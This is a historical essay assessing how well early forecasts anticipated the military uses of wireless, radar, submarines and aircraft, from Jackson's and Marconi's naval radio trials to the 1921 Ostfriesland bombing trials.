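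Official interest wavered after Jackson left for Paris in 1897. According to the Comms Museum, a naval history site, the *Defiance* report for 1898 was discouraging about the experiments. The Admiralty also worried that radio waves might ignite gunpowder aboard ship, and consulted Lord Kelvin and the Post Office engineer William Preece, who correctly saw no real danger. In the 1899 manoeuvres Marconi's sets worked over sixty to seventy miles. Bruton found that the Admiralty was uneasy about their lack of privacy, but it ordered 32 in July 1900.

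The US Navy ran its own trials in the autumn of 1899. *Negotiations With the British Marconi Company*, by Captain Linwood Howeth (1963), reprints much of the report. Marconi put sets aboard the cruiser *New York* and the battleship *Massachusetts*, with a third on shore in New Jersey, and the two ships exchanged messages at up to 36.5 miles. When two stations transmitted at the same time, the receiver printed nonsense. The trial board wrote that interference was "complete" in every case, and that "all the receiving wires within range receive the impulses". Marconi told the board he could prevent the interference but would not show how, partly because he had not finished patenting the method. The board still recommended a trial in the fleet.

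The finding was accurate, but the officers treated the effect mainly as an obstacle to reading their own messages. In the passages Howeth reprints, they do not warn that an enemy could also read those messages. They did consider ciphers, since one of them doubted that the receiver was accurate enough to record enciphered text. In January 1900 the *New York Herald* wrongly predicted that the next war's Admiral Dewey would hide his position from the enemy by signaling with electric waves instead of lamps. Howeth points out that lamps had revealed Dewey's position over a tiny distance compared with the distances at which later navies located ships by their radio.

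### Early warnings about interception

The clearest early warning came in an editorial in *The Times* on 18 August 1899, which Satia quotes. Its writer thought that sending a signal in all directions could be "far more compromising in time of war" than sweeping a searchlight. The comparison was a good one, because a radio signal, like a searchlight, can give away a ship's position even when the message is in code.

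In October 1901 a correspondent who signed himself "X" told readers of The Spectator that in recent manoeuvres any ship that wanted to could apparently intercept any other's wireless messages. He had also heard that a British cruiser had read all the orders of a French warship it met by accident in fog. In June 1903 the magician and inventor Nevil Maskelyne sent insulting messages into a public demonstration of Marconi's system in London, to show that its tuning did not keep out other people's signals.

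Most critics responded by demanding better tuning. X hoped for forty thousand separate "tones", with each user keeping to his own. He also predicted that people would carry wireless telephones as commonly as card-cases. He was right, though he expected the telephones to work through the ground via a walking-stick or boot. None of these writers predicted that navies would keep permanent staffs of listeners and codebreakers.

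### Tesla's boat and Marconi's remark about war

Nikola Tesla's US patent of November 1898, *Method of and Apparatus for Controlling Mechanism of Moving Vessels or Vehicles*, described a boat that an operator could steer by radio. Each pulse made a tube of metal grains conduct, and a relay then moved a switch one step. Successive steps turned the rudder one way, held it, turned it the other way and held it again. A quick series of pulses worked lamps or other devices without moving the rudder. Any pulse the receiver picked up would move the switch, so an enemy might also have steered the boat. Tesla relied on tuning to shut out other signals. He thought one operator could direct many boats at once.

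Tesla wrote that his invention's greatest value lay in its "certain and unlimited destructiveness", which would tend to bring permanent peace. Electrical Review's *Nikola Tesla's Latest Invention* repeated the hope in its headline. Newspapers also reported his claim that 200 or 300 tons of dynamite, exploded a mile from the largest ship, would raise a wave big enough to overwhelm it. In 1946 the United States exploded an atomic bomb with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT underwater at Bikini, and target ships a mile away stayed afloat.

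PBS quotes Tesla as angrily telling a *New York Times* writer that the boat was no wireless torpedo but "the first of a race of robots". He cannot have used those words in 1898, because the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced "robot" in a play published in 1920. The patent, which is safer evidence, lists rescue, mail and whaling among the boat's uses but ranks warfare as the most important.

Popular Science's *Read Nikola Tesla’s Drone Patent… From 1898* judges that Tesla was right about how to steer remote-controlled machines and wrong about their destructive power. The Kettering Bug, an American flying bomb of 1918, flew a preset distance without radio control. Off Belgium, German operators on shore steered explosive motorboats through a long cable, using directions radioed from an observing aeroplane. One boat hit the British warship *Erebus* in October 1917 but did not sink it. Between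 the wars, navies used radio control mostly for gunnery targets. X had hoped that wireless torpedoes would replace many of Britain's coastal forts, but they never did. A radio-guided German bomb sank a battleship, the Italian *Roma*, in September 1943, almost 45 years after Tesla's patent.

Marconi's best-known forecast is that the wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". Ivan Narodny (1912) quotes him in *Marconi's Plans for the World*, an interview in the October issue of *Technical World Magazine*. The rest of the interview is mostly about sending power without wires to run mills, heat houses and fertilise fields, so the remark is not really a forecast about wireless messages. Marconi doesn't explain why war would become ridiculous, and elsewhere he lists military purposes among the possible uses of wireless power.

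The exact wording is also doubtful. Narodny quotes Marconi as saying that he had never written a line for any publication, although the Royal Institution had printed his lecture on wireless in 1900. Narodny also reports that Marconi sent a message from England to his parents in Italy before August 1898, at a time when his sets could barely cross the Bristol Channel. Perhaps Marconi was joking, or Narodny misheard. In the interview, less than two years before the First World War began, Marconi also repeats Crookes's twenty-year-old mistake, saying that tuning will easily stop strangers from intercepting signals.

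### Messages and command at sea

The South African War supported Jackson's forecast that wireless was best suited to use at sea. Marconi's sets failed the British army in 1899, amid thunderstorms, rocky hills and trouble with the aerial poles. The navy took them over for its blockade of Delagoa Bay, and by April 1900 ships there were receiving messages over fifty miles. One cruiser passed messages to a land telegraph, which connected the ships with headquarters nearly a thousand miles away.

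In May 1905, wireless helped the Japanese begin the decisive Battle of Tsushima on favorable terms. Before dawn on 27 May, the armed merchant ship *Shinano Maru* found the Russian fleet heading for the strait between Korea and Japan. Its report reached Admiral Togo through other ships, and he put to sea within a few hours. The Russian commander, Rozhestvensky, kept his ships silent and refused to let one of them, the *Ural*, try to jam the Japanese reports with its powerful transmitter. The Russian fleet lost all eight of its battleships. Togo's faster ships and better-trained gunners also contributed to the victory, but without wireless he might have met the Russians later or missed them.

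Navies found it harder to direct fleets from a capital by radio than to send sighting reports. Howeth (1963), in *Early Growth of Naval Communications*, finds that every US naval surface vessel had radio by the summer of 1907, but the navy was slow to use it to control the fleet. As Sondhaus says, within two decades of 1896 navies could command ships at greater distances than ever before. This also meant that mistakes at headquarters could misdirect distant ships. On 8 August 1914 the Admiralty wrongly told its Mediterranean commander that war with Austria-Hungary had begun. He broke off his pursuit of the German battlecruiser *Goeben* for about a day, and the *Goeben* reached Turkey.

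At Jutland, on 31 May 1916, the British still relied heavily on flags for manoeuvring. Admiral Beatty's signal to turn towards the enemy did not reach his four most powerful battleships, because the flags were hard to read in the smoke and nobody promptly repeated the order by lamp. The four ships steamed the wrong way for several minutes and joined the fight late. That night several British ships saw German battleships crossing behind the main fleet but did not report them to Admiral Jellicoe, the commander-in-chief. Better transmitters would not have helped much, since the captains either assumed that he already knew or feared that a message would give away their position.

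### Directing artillery from the air

One of the American observers in 1899, Lieutenant Commander Qualtrough, told a reporter that Marconi's system would have let marines ashore at Guantánamo direct their ships' guns. He foresaw that wireless could be used to direct gunfire, but not that the observers would be in aeroplanes. In April 1904 a Japanese ship off Port Arthur sent corrections by wireless to cruisers shelling the harbour, but Russian operators jammed the signals.

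Bruton explains that early aeroplanes were too weak and cramped for the heavy radio sets. British army engineers were, however, working with wireless in balloons by 1907. British airmen first corrected artillery fire by radio in September 1914, on the river Aisne in France. For most of the war they could send messages but not receive them, so gunners replied by laying strips of cloth on the ground. The interference the US board had recorded also limited how many aircraft could work along one stretch of front.

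### Signals intelligence in the First World War

In August 1914 two Russian armies entered East Prussia with too little telephone wire and too few trained cipher clerks. Some units did not hold the same cipher keys, so their commanders radioed orders without encrypting them. On 25 August the Germans intercepted messages showing that the northern army would advance slowly and where the southern one was going. They could then leave a thin screen in the north and concentrate against the southern army near Tannenberg, where they took about 90,000 prisoners by their own count. German officers had begun moving troops before they read the messages, but the intercepts made their dangerous plan much safer.

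Britain set up a more lasting codebreaking operation. The German cruiser *Magdeburg* ran aground in the Baltic in August 1914, and the Russians recovered copies of its codebook and gave one to the Admiralty. With this and other captured books, a staff known as Room 40, after its office number, was reading much of the German navy's traffic by the end of the year. Room 40 warned of the German sortie that led to the battle of the Dogger Bank in January 1915, and its warning before Jutland let the British fleet leave harbour more than two hours before the Germans did. Jackson, who had once hoped for a radio range of three miles, was by then First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy.

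Direction finding could locate a transmitter without anyone reading its messages. The signal strength in a loop aerial changes as the loop turns, which gives the transmitter's bearing, and bearings from two stations cross at its position. A one-degree error at 200 miles misplaces a ship by about 3.5 miles, which is still accurate enough to show that a fleet has left port. *The Times* had described this danger in 1899, before navies had the means to exploit it.

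Information also had to reach the right person in a usable form. On the day of Jutland, an Admiralty officer asked Room 40 where the German flagship's call sign was and learned that it was in harbour. He told Jellicoe that the flagship was still there. The codebreakers knew that the German commander, Admiral Scheer, transferred the call sign to a shore station whenever he sailed, but the officer hadn't asked what it meant. About four hours later, Beatty's scouts sighted Scheer's fleet at sea. That night the Admiralty sent Jellicoe a correct report of Scheer's course, which Jellicoe had reason to distrust. It did not pass on an intercepted request for airships to scout Scheer's route home, and Scheer escaped.

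The strategic effect was still large. Room 40 gave the British fleet a good chance of warning when the Germans came out, so the fleet could wait in port, saving fuel and avoiding submarines. Britain cut Germany's overseas telegraph cables on the first full day of war, which forced Germany to send messages by radio or over other countries' cables. In January 1917 Room 40 intercepted a telegram in which Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication in March angered Americans already facing submarine attacks, and Congress declared war in April. Historians disagree about how much the telegram contributed to that decision beyond the effect of the submarine attacks.

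Navies had known for years that others could hear them, but they went on transmitting, partly because an admiral with ships spread over hundreds of miles of sea had no other quick way to command them. He could see the benefit of a message within minutes, but he rarely learned what an enemy had gained from it, because enemies kept successful interceptions secret. The Germans also trusted their codes too much. When British ships kept turning up in the right place, German officers suspected spies and fishing boats, and the navy kept its main compromised codebook in use into 1917. The British were more careful, using land lines in harbour and often keeping radio silence at sea, but the Germans read some of their signals as well.

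### Propaganda broadcasting

Satia finds that none of the main inventors was trying to make radio a mass medium. Oliver Lodge, a physicist and rival of Marconi, came closest in January 1898 when he said that people sometimes wanted to "shout to the world", for example to send political speeches to newspapers. *The Electrician*, a trade journal, saw little use in waves that spread in all directions. Satia argues that preparation for war, and then the war in South Africa, made private messages between two points seem the proper use of radio.

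Lodge's example fitted the First World War fairly well. Germany sent news in Morse to newspapers in neutral countries, and the Bolsheviks announced their revolution by radio in 1917. Broadcasters could not speak directly to foreign households until receivers became cheap. The Soviet Union began regular foreign-language broadcasts in 1929, German stations attacked the Austrian government in 1933 and 1934, and the BBC started an Arabic service in January 1938, partly to answer Italian broadcasts. Hardly anyone measured the audiences for these programmes well, so it is hard to say how many minds they changed.

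### From a death ray to radar

According to Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industry, Jackson proposed in 1891 to use electromagnetic waves to detect torpedo boats. Bruton describes his aim as identifying ships, and Jackson built a signalling set, which would let a friendly boat announce itself by radio. His proposal therefore does not seem to have anticipated radar, which finds an object by the radio waves it reflects.

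Christian Hülsmeyer, a German engineer, has a much better claim. In May 1904 he demonstrated an apparatus in Cologne that sent out radio waves and rang a bell when a ship on the Rhine reflected them. It could show a ship's direction but not its distance, and neither navies nor shipping companies adopted it. In June 1922 Marconi told engineers in New York that a ship should be able to detect another ship nearby, even in fog, by sending out a radio beam and picking up the reflection. A few months later two US Navy researchers, Albert Taylor and Leo Young, noticed that a passing steamer disturbed their radio signals. They suggested using the effect to detect enemy ships at night, but the navy did not fund the work.

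Inventors had been offering "death rays" to governments since the 1920s. In January 1935 Harry Wimperis, director of scientific research at the British Air Ministry, asked the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt whether such a ray was possible. Watson-Watt asked his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, to calculate how much radio power would heat eight pints of water from 98 to 105 degrees Fahrenheit at a distance of about five kilometres. Eight pints represented the blood in a man's body, and 105 degrees a dangerous fever.

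A rough calculation shows why the ray was impractical. Eight pints of water weigh about 4.5 kilograms, and heating them by 7 degrees Fahrenheit (3.9 degrees Celsius) takes about 74,000 joules. To receive that much energy in ten minutes, the pilot must absorb about 120 watts. At a distance of 5 kilometres, a transmitter radiating equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere of 4π × 5,000² ≈ 314 million square metres. If the pilot absorbs all the power reaching one square metre, the transmitter must radiate about 38 billion watts. An aerial that concentrated the power a hundredfold would still need 380 million watts. The aircraft's metal skin would also shield him.

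Wilkins mentioned that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft disturbing their radio reception, and Watson-Watt asked him to calculate whether a receiver could detect the power an aircraft reflected. Wilkins treated the wing as an aerial about 25 metres long, half the length of a 50-metre wave, and found that the echo should be strong enough. A good receiver can detect far less than a millionth of a millionth of the power needed to give a man a fever. On 26 February 1935 the two men tested the idea near Daventry, using a BBC transmitter and a Heyford bomber, and followed the aircraft for about eight miles. By September 1939 Britain had a chain of about twenty radar stations, which later helped to prove forecasts about bombers wrong.

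Watson-Watt's forecast was the best supported in this group, because he based it on a calculation and tested it within weeks. Researchers in Germany and the United States were already working on radar, so someone would probably have built it without the British question, though the question did affect how soon Britain had it.

### The forecasts scored by role

| Role | Early forecast | Regular or notable military use | Score |
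|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between ships and to shore | Jackson, 1896 | From 1900 | Right on role, and useful within four years |
| Central command of fleets | The US board, 1899, for signals within a squadron | By 1914 | Partly right, with little thought for mistaken orders from a distance |
| Directing artillery from aircraft | Qualtrough, 1899, for men on shore | From September 1914 | Right about the job, without the aircraft |
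| Remote-controlled weapons | Marconi, 1896; Tesla, 1898 | 1943, for sinking a battleship | Feasible, but decades early and wrong about peace |
| Signals intelligence | *The Times*, 1899; X, 1901 | From August 1914 | Danger foreseen, scale missed |
| Propaganda broadcasting | Lodge, 1898, in passing | Mostly from 1929 | Barely foreseen |
| Detection by echo | Hülsmeyer, 1904; Marconi, 1922 | By 1939 | Right, but navies and shipping companies did little about it |

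Commercial interest probably explains some of this pattern. Marconi, Tesla and Hülsmeyer all had apparatus to promote, and they described what a buyer could do with it. Navies could listen to an enemy with little more than the receivers they already owned, so before 1914 no inventor stood to make much money by predicting interception, and no naval department's budget depended on it.

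## What naval experts said about submarines before 1914

Before the First World War, some experts thought submarines would achieve little and would drown their own crews, while others believed they had made battleships useless. They argued mostly about fighting between warships. Few people predicted that submarines would do their greatest damage to merchant ships, and several who considered the possibility thought no civilised state would allow such attacks.

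A submarine of 1914 was a small surface ship that could dive. It usually travelled on the surface, powered by an oil engine that also charged its batteries. It ran on the batteries under water, slowly and for a limited time. Its main weapon was the torpedo, which drove itself through the water and hit a ship below the waterline.

### Whether the boats would work

H. G. Wells's forecasts about submarines were much less accurate than his forecasts about aeroplanes. In *Anticipations* (1901), he wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. He thought foul air would make the men ill, and that they would be almost blind under water while fast surface ships hunted them with rams and nets. At most, he expected submarines to be useful in rivers, harbours and narrow seas, where they would help whichever navy was already stronger. Wells treated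 the faults of the earliest boats as permanent, although periscopes, engines and torpedoes were improving. Many people shared his view. According to *War in the Underseas*, in August 1914 the British public still associated submarines with death for their own crews.

By 1914, few officers denied that a submarine could dive, travel and fire a torpedo, but they disagreed about its role. The larger navies mostly thought submarines were best suited to scouting, according to the encyclopedia article *Naval Warfare* (1914-1918-online). *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*, from the same encyclopedia, explains that German planners wanted submarines to wear down the British fleet, which they expected to blockade German ports at close range. This forecast of the submarine's role failed because the British adapted and blockaded from a distance instead.

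Alfred von Tirpitz, who built Germany's battle fleet, declined to spend much on submarines before the war. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, reports that Tirpitz feared taking money from battleships and creating a "museum of experiments". Submarines did go out of date quickly. Fisher (1919), in *Records*, complains that by October 1914 Britain had scrapped eighteen submarines that were only nine or ten years old. But Tirpitz's caution left Germany with just 28 boats when the war began.

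### Percy Scott's letter to The Times

Admiral Sir Percy Scott, who was famous for improving the Royal Navy's gunnery, wrote a letter in December 1913 arguing that submarines had made battleships useless. He held it back because a member of Parliament warned him that people who wanted a smaller navy would use it to cut the naval budget. *The Times* published his views on 5 June 1914.

*Admiral Sir Percy Scott* (Burroughs, 2015) reprints most of Scott's argument. Scott wrote that no surface ship would dare approach a coast that submarines defended, so battleships could no longer bombard ports, blockade them or escort a landing. He said they could not fight the enemy's fleet either, because no fleet would risk going to sea. He cited recent manoeuvres as evidence. He wanted "an enormous fleet of submarines, airships, and aeroplanes" and a few fast cruisers. According to *Future of Submarines*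 (New Zealand Herald, 1914), he added in July that this fleet would cost more than the existing one because Britain would need so many boats.

Scott was much less clear about trade. If British submarines closed the exits from the North Sea and the Mediterranean, he found it "difficult to see how our commerce can be much interfered with". He was thinking of enemy cruisers, which would need coal and a way out. But he also warned, in the fuller text of his letter that a New Zealand newspaper, the *Dominion*, printed as *Submarine Menace*, that enemy submarines would come over and destroy anything they could reach. He did not explain how both could be true. Scott (1919) summarised the letter after the war in *Fifty Years in the Royal Navy*, keeping the warning but leaving out the reassurance.

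The same memoir reprints many of the replies. Lord Sydenham, a former secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, called Scott's theory a "fantastic dream", and the *Pall Mall Gazette* said it was close to "midsummer madness". Admiral Sir Francis Bridgeman, a recent First Sea Lord, described submarines as "inaccurate and undeveloped weapons". Lord Charles Beresford, another admiral, said they could operate only by day in clear weather and often had to return to harbour to charge their batteries, but he was wrong about the batteries. Admiral Reginald Bacon also doubted that Scott knew enough to write with such authority. Fisher believed Bacon had done more to develop the submarine than anyone living, so not all the critics were ignorant of submarines.

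Early in the war, the sceptics seemed to be right. On 9 August 1914 the British cruiser *Birmingham* rammed and sank the German submarine U 15. The Spectator (1914) printed a writer's view that this first encounter had confirmed the opinion of most naval experts. Six weeks later, U 9 sank three old British cruisers, *Aboukir*, *Hogue* and *Cressy*, in about an hour and a half, killing more than 1,400 men. In October Admiral Jellicoe moved the main British fleet from its base at Scapa Flow until the navy could protect the anchorage against submarines. Beresford had said submarines could not work at night, and *The Engineer* had written that fleets could ignore them in rough weather. In the early hours of 1 January 1915, in rough weather, U 24 sank the battleship *Formidable* in the Channel.

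But Scott overestimated submarines. Both main fleets kept putting to sea, usually escorted by destroyers, and about 250 warships met at Jutland. German submarines sank several older battleships during the war but never a dreadnought, the modern type on which both fleets relied. Scott had also offered to take submarines through any harbour barrier and sink or damage every ship inside, but no German submarine sank a warship in Scapa Flow during that war.

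Scott selected the criticisms he reprinted to show how foolish his critics had been, but some of the criticisms were right. *The Observer* had written that submarines were little danger to a fleet under way and that a torpedo might not destroy a battleship. In November 1916 a British submarine hit two German dreadnoughts, and both got home. A fair verdict on Scott's forecast comes from a British naval annual for 1915, quoted by Burroughs, which judged that submarines had changed naval strategy enormously even if they had not driven the battleship off the seas.

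### Fisher on merchant ships

Admiral John Fisher, First Sea Lord from 1904 to 1910, had supported submarines for years. About a decade before the war, he wrote about what they could do to battle fleets and crowded troopships. By January 1914 he was also worried about the danger to merchant ships, and that spring he sent the prime minister a memorandum on submarines. Hansard (1918), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that Winston Churchill, the First Lord of the Admiralty, also received it, but the Board of Admiralty and the Committee of Imperial Defence did not.

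Fisher argued that a submarine captain who caught a merchant ship could only sink her or let her go. The captain had no spare men to sail her to port as a prize, could not escort her there himself, and would gain little by disabling her engines. A navy that used submarines against trade would therefore have to sink the ships it caught. Fisher considered requiring a warning shot but thought it useless, because the captain would still have no option except to sink the ship. He also pointed out that flags were hard to tell apart through a periscope, and that arming British merchant ships would give a submarine captain an excuse to fire first. Fisher called submarine warfare against merchant ships barbarous but expected that Germany might use it.

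This was the best pre-war argument about submarines and trade, because Fisher worked from what the boat could and could not do. His other forecasts in the memorandum were weaker. He saw no answer to the attacks except reprisals, and did not foresee convoys. He also wrote that surface ships could no longer maintain or prevent a blockade. Britain's surface ships then blockaded Germany for the whole war, and Fisher says in the preface to *Records* that an effective blockade won the war.

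Fisher (1913) argued in a June memorandum that submarines made it impossible for large warships to operate in the Mediterranean or for trade to pass through it. The Allies lost many ships there, and in 1916 Britain began sending part of its Far Eastern trade round Africa, but both warships and merchant ships continued to use the Mediterranean.

### Conan Doyle's story and the admirals' replies

Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, published the story "Danger!" in *The Strand Magazine* in July 1914. In it, a small country called Norland quarrels with Britain over a colonial frontier. The British destroy Norland's fleet within a week, but Captain Sirius takes eight submarines to the approaches to British ports and sinks merchant ships. Food prices rise, and after about a month Britain makes peace (Johnson 2014, *Conan Doyle on the Eve of World War One*). Conan Doyle wanted Britain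 to grow more food, build railway tunnels under the Channel and carry food in merchant submarines.

The magazine asked naval men and writers for their opinions and printed their replies with the story. The Weekly Dispatch's *Stolen Blockade Plan* (1915) later reprinted extracts from eight of the replies.

| Commentator | What the boats could do | Whether a state would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Admiral Kennedy | A lot of damage, but eight could not destroy the whole import trade | — |
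| Admiral Seymour | What the story described, with very good luck | — |
| Admiral Domvile | They could not stay at sea so long without refuelling | — |
| Admiral Penrose-Fitzgerald | — | No civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships |
| Admiral Henderson | Even part of the destruction would take many more boats | No nation would permit the sinking of neutral ships, and the officers responsible could be shot |
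| Fred Jane, editor of *Fighting Ships* | Not yet capable of so much damage | Called sinking neutral ships piracy and wanted to hang the crews |
| Frank Bullen, writer of sea stories | "Eminently probable" | Implied yes |
| Arnold White, journalist | Food supply was Britain's weak point | The danger would probably come from a great power |

In the extracts, Bullen and White agreed with Conan Doyle, Seymour came close to agreeing, and Kennedy doubted only the scale. This contradicts a later account, The Riddle of the Sands' *Great Britain and the Next War*, which says that all seven experts who replied "poured scorn" on the story.

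Domvile's objection no longer applied to the newest boats. In April and May 1915, U 21 travelled from Germany to the Adriatic in about eighteen days. A supply ship met it off Spain, but the oil was unsuitable, so the submarine finished the voyage on the fuel it had left home with. Kennedy and Henderson were right that eight boats were too few.

The story also reached the German navy. Herwig reports that Captain Magnus von Levetzow, later the High Sea Fleet's chief of operations, read it soon after the war began. He passed it to Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who took command of the fleet in 1916, and to Kaiser Wilhelm II. Levetzow then claimed to have been the "midwife" of unrestricted submarine warfare, the sinking of merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. The story may have helped to bring about what it predicted, but the evidence is weak, because Levetzow had an interest in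 taking credit and German officers had other reasons to consider such a campaign. Hurd (1921), in *History of the Great War*, traces the idea to U 9's success against the three cruisers, which suggested how easily submarines could destroy unarmed ships.

### Predicting conduct from existing rules

Domvile and Jane doubted that the boats could do what Conan Doyle described. Penrose-Fitzgerald doubted that a state would order its crews to do it, and Henderson doubted both. Terraine says in *The U-Boat Wars, 1916-1945* that the British navy's leaders, Churchill and the First Sea Lord, Prince Louis of Battenberg, rejected Fisher's warning because they believed no civilised power would adopt such methods. Terraine thinks most of the German Admiralty would have agreed.

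Hurd goes further, claiming that hardly any naval officer of any country seriously considered that vessels unable to supply prize crews or keep their victims safe might attack trade. Fisher is a clear exception. Hurd's evidence is that Germany had only 28 submarines. This shows that Germany had not prepared for such a campaign, but not that nobody had thought of one.

Churchill and the admirals assumed that Germany would obey the law of naval war, even though doing so was much harder and riskier for a submarine than for earlier raiders. A warship was expected to stop a merchant ship, examine its papers and cargo, and take it into port if the law allowed its capture. If the warship had to sink the ship instead, it first had to put the people aboard in a place of safety. A cruiser with several hundred men could usually do this. A submarine with about thirty could not spare men to sail a captured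 ship into port or take many people aboard, and if it surfaced to give a warning, the merchant ship might ram it or open fire.

They also assumed that the war would leave German attitudes unchanged. In December 1914 Tirpitz told an American reporter that "England wants to starve us into submission; we can play the same game". German practice was already changing, though slowly. In October 1914 U 17 sank the steamer *Glitra*, the first merchant ship lost to a submarine in the war, but the Germans let the crew take to the boats. In the *German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain, 4 February 1915*, the German navy declared the waters around Britain a war zone and told neutral countries that submarines might sink their ships there without warning. Three months later, U 20 torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,100 people, 128 of them American.

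Henderson had expected other nations to prevent this by punishing the officers. Britain was already at war with Germany and had little left to threaten, but the United States could still join the war. American protests led Germany to restrict its submarines in 1915 and again in the spring of 1916, and it did not abandon the restrictions until February 1917. So the rules affected German conduct for about two years, mainly because a powerful neutral country objected when Germany broke them. Churchill and the admirals would have done better to ask how much Germany stood to gain by breaking the rules and what other countries could do in response.

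Fisher had expected the crews of merchant ships to disappear with their ships or leave a few survivors in boats. But in the autumn of 1916, German submarines sank a great deal of shipping and usually gave the crews time to leave.

### How many submarines a blockade needed

Lieutenant Blum, a German submarine officer, estimated in 1914 how many boats a campaign against British trade would take. Historians usually give his answer as 222. Germany had 28, and only about ten had diesel engines, which were safer and more economical than the older type. A navy needs far more boats than it keeps on patrol, because the others are travelling, refitting or resting their crews. If one boat in three could be on patrol at any time, 222 boats would put 74 on patrol, Germany's 28 would put about nine, and Conan Doyle's eight would put two or three.

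Germany never had 222 submarines in service at once during the war, so nobody can say whether Blum's number would have been enough, but he was right that 28 were far too few. Submarines sank only three British merchant ships in 1914. In March 1915, after a week without sinkings, The Spectator (1915) called the new campaign an "amazing fiasco". This was premature, but British losses in the campaign's first phase averaged only about 83,000 tons a month, or roughly a million tons a year, from a merchant fleet that began the war with about 21 million. Kennedy's reply to the *Strand* described this phase well.

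The submarines also forced Britain to devote vessels and men to defence. Hurd describes a patrol force of trawlers, yachts and other small craft that eventually had nearly 4,000 vessels and nearly 50,000 officers and men to deal with submarines and mines. Almost none of the pre-war forecasters had considered this effort, which Britain had to keep up even in months when few ships were sunk.

Conan Doyle expected Germany's 1915 submarine blockade to fail. He told the *Weekly Dispatch* that it was "murderous and unscrupulous but futile", and that the danger would have been real if the war had come five years later. According to The New York Times' *Doyle Doesn't Fear Submarine Raids* (1915), he said his story was about future inventions, but in the story Captain Sirius says there was nothing peculiar about his submarines. Conan Doyle was right about the target but badly wrong about the number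 of boats. His revised date was also too late, since German submarines were sinking more than 300,000 tons of Allied and neutral shipping a month by the last months of 1916.

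## Manoeuvres, bombing trials and war games used as forecasts

Armies and navies could also test a new device by having soldiers or sailors attempt a task with it. Such a trial becomes a forecast when somebody uses its result to predict what will happen in a war. One success shows that a task is possible, but not how often it will succeed in battle. In peacetime trials, nobody is trying to kill the participants, safety rules forbid some of the most important actions, and umpires have to guess what a weapon would have done.

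### Finding an army from the air

For its autumn manoeuvres in Picardy in 1910, the French army divided ten or fifteen aeroplanes between the two sides. Grahame-White and Harper reprint two reports by Lieutenant Sido, who observed while Adjutant Menard flew. One morning they covered 60 kilometres in 65 minutes and found an infantry brigade on the march, six parked artillery batteries and three squadrons of cavalry hiding behind a village. Another morning, their commander wanted to know whether troops he had attacked the night before would stand or retreat. In 23 minutes Sido saw mainly cavalry and rearguards, which meant the enemy was retreating.

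A correspondent of *The Times* concluded that the aeroplane "must revolutionise the whole service of reconnaissance", given a trained pilot and a skilled observer. The observer's skill mattered, since Sido said he had needed quite a number of flights before he could observe accurately. Two good reports show that aerial reconnaissance was possible, but they don't give a success rate for all the machines, and nobody on the ground was shooting at the aircraft.

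The British army manoeuvres of September 1912 came closer to a controlled comparison. In Raleigh's account, each side had two divisions and seven aeroplanes, with Haig attacking from the east and General Grierson defending. On the Sunday before the manoeuvres began, Grierson's cavalry commander told him not to expect definite information until Tuesday. The aeroplanes took off at six on Monday morning, and soon after nine Grierson knew where all the enemy's troops were. He left only an aeroplane to watch the two roads on one flank, concentrated his force elsewhere and finished the manoeuvres a day early.

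Grierson also had the airship *Gamma*, which sent him wireless reports from up to 35 miles away. Haig's wireless airship had broken down over London, so the sides were unequal, and nobody can say how much the radio contributed to Grierson's victory. Grierson wrote that aircraft had "revolutionized the art of war", and that the first step in a war would be to get rid of the enemy's aircraft.

The scouting reports of August 1914 confirmed his main conclusion. But the wireless he had valued highly was useless during the retreat from Mons, because nobody could set up receiving stations on the ground. British troops fired at their own aircraft, a danger that manoeuvres without live ammunition could hardly have revealed. Some observers also struggled to persuade commanders that their reports were true.

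In 1913 planners sent four divisions and a squadron of twelve aeroplanes against a skeleton army, so the squadron had almost nothing to find. Its commander, Major Brooke-Popham, still learned from the exercise by considering what would have happened in a war. One machine crashed and four landed where an enemy would have captured them, so the squadron would have lost five machines in four days, or about a tenth of its strength a day, even without enemy fire. He also noticed that reports about nearby cavalry took two hours or more to pass through headquarters to the officers who needed them.

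### The bombing of the Ostfriesland

After the First World War, Brigadier General William Mitchell, assistant chief of the US Army's air service, campaigned for a separate air force. He said aircraft could sink battleships and would make surface navies obsolete. In June and July 1921 the US Navy held bombing trials off Virginia, mostly against captured German ships, and invited the army to take part.

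Captain Alfred Johnson, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft, published the results that October in *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921). The figures in this table come from that work.

| Target | Condition | Bombs dropped | Direct hits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine U-117 | At anchor | 12 | 2 | Sank |
| Destroyer G-102 | At anchor | 88, half of them only 25 pounds | 24 | Sank |
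| Cruiser *Frankfurt* | At anchor | 74 | 12 | Sank |
| Battleship *Ostfriesland* | At anchor | 64 | 16 | Sank |
| Old battleship *Iowa* | Moving slowly under radio control | 80 dummies | 2 | Not at risk |

According to Johnson's later account, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, the navy wanted to learn what each size of bomb did to a hull. It planned to start with small bombs and have a board of officers inspect the damage between attacks. Mitchell wanted instead to use everything available and sink the ships as fast as possible.

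The first day's bombs did little visible damage to the *Ostfriesland*, but those that burst in the water beside her opened leaks. By morning she was three feet low at the stern. Five 1,000-pound bombs followed, and then Mitchell's airmen dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. None of the seven hit her, but three burst close enough to damage the hull badly, and she sank 22 minutes after the first of them fell.

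The ship had no crew to pump out water or close off flooded compartments, no guns firing back and no fighters overhead. The bombers flew low in good summer weather, following a line of destroyers that marked the way from the airfield. Johnson lists most of these conditions himself, in a passage from the official observers' report. The observers still concluded that the aeroplane was a powerful weapon, because every ship bombed with live bombs had sunk.

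The Joint Army and Navy Board, a committee of senior officers from both services, accepted that bombs could defeat the ships' protection. But it held that the trials "do not prove that the battleship is obsolete" (quoted in JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete*, 2021), and pointed out that darkness and fog would hamper aircraft searching for ships. A cable in the New Zealand Times, *Battleship Supreme* (1921), reports that the Board also thought air services a vital adjunct to the fleet. Mitchell was right that aircraft could sink a battleship, but sinking this one did not settle whether navies still needed battleships, as the Board recognised.

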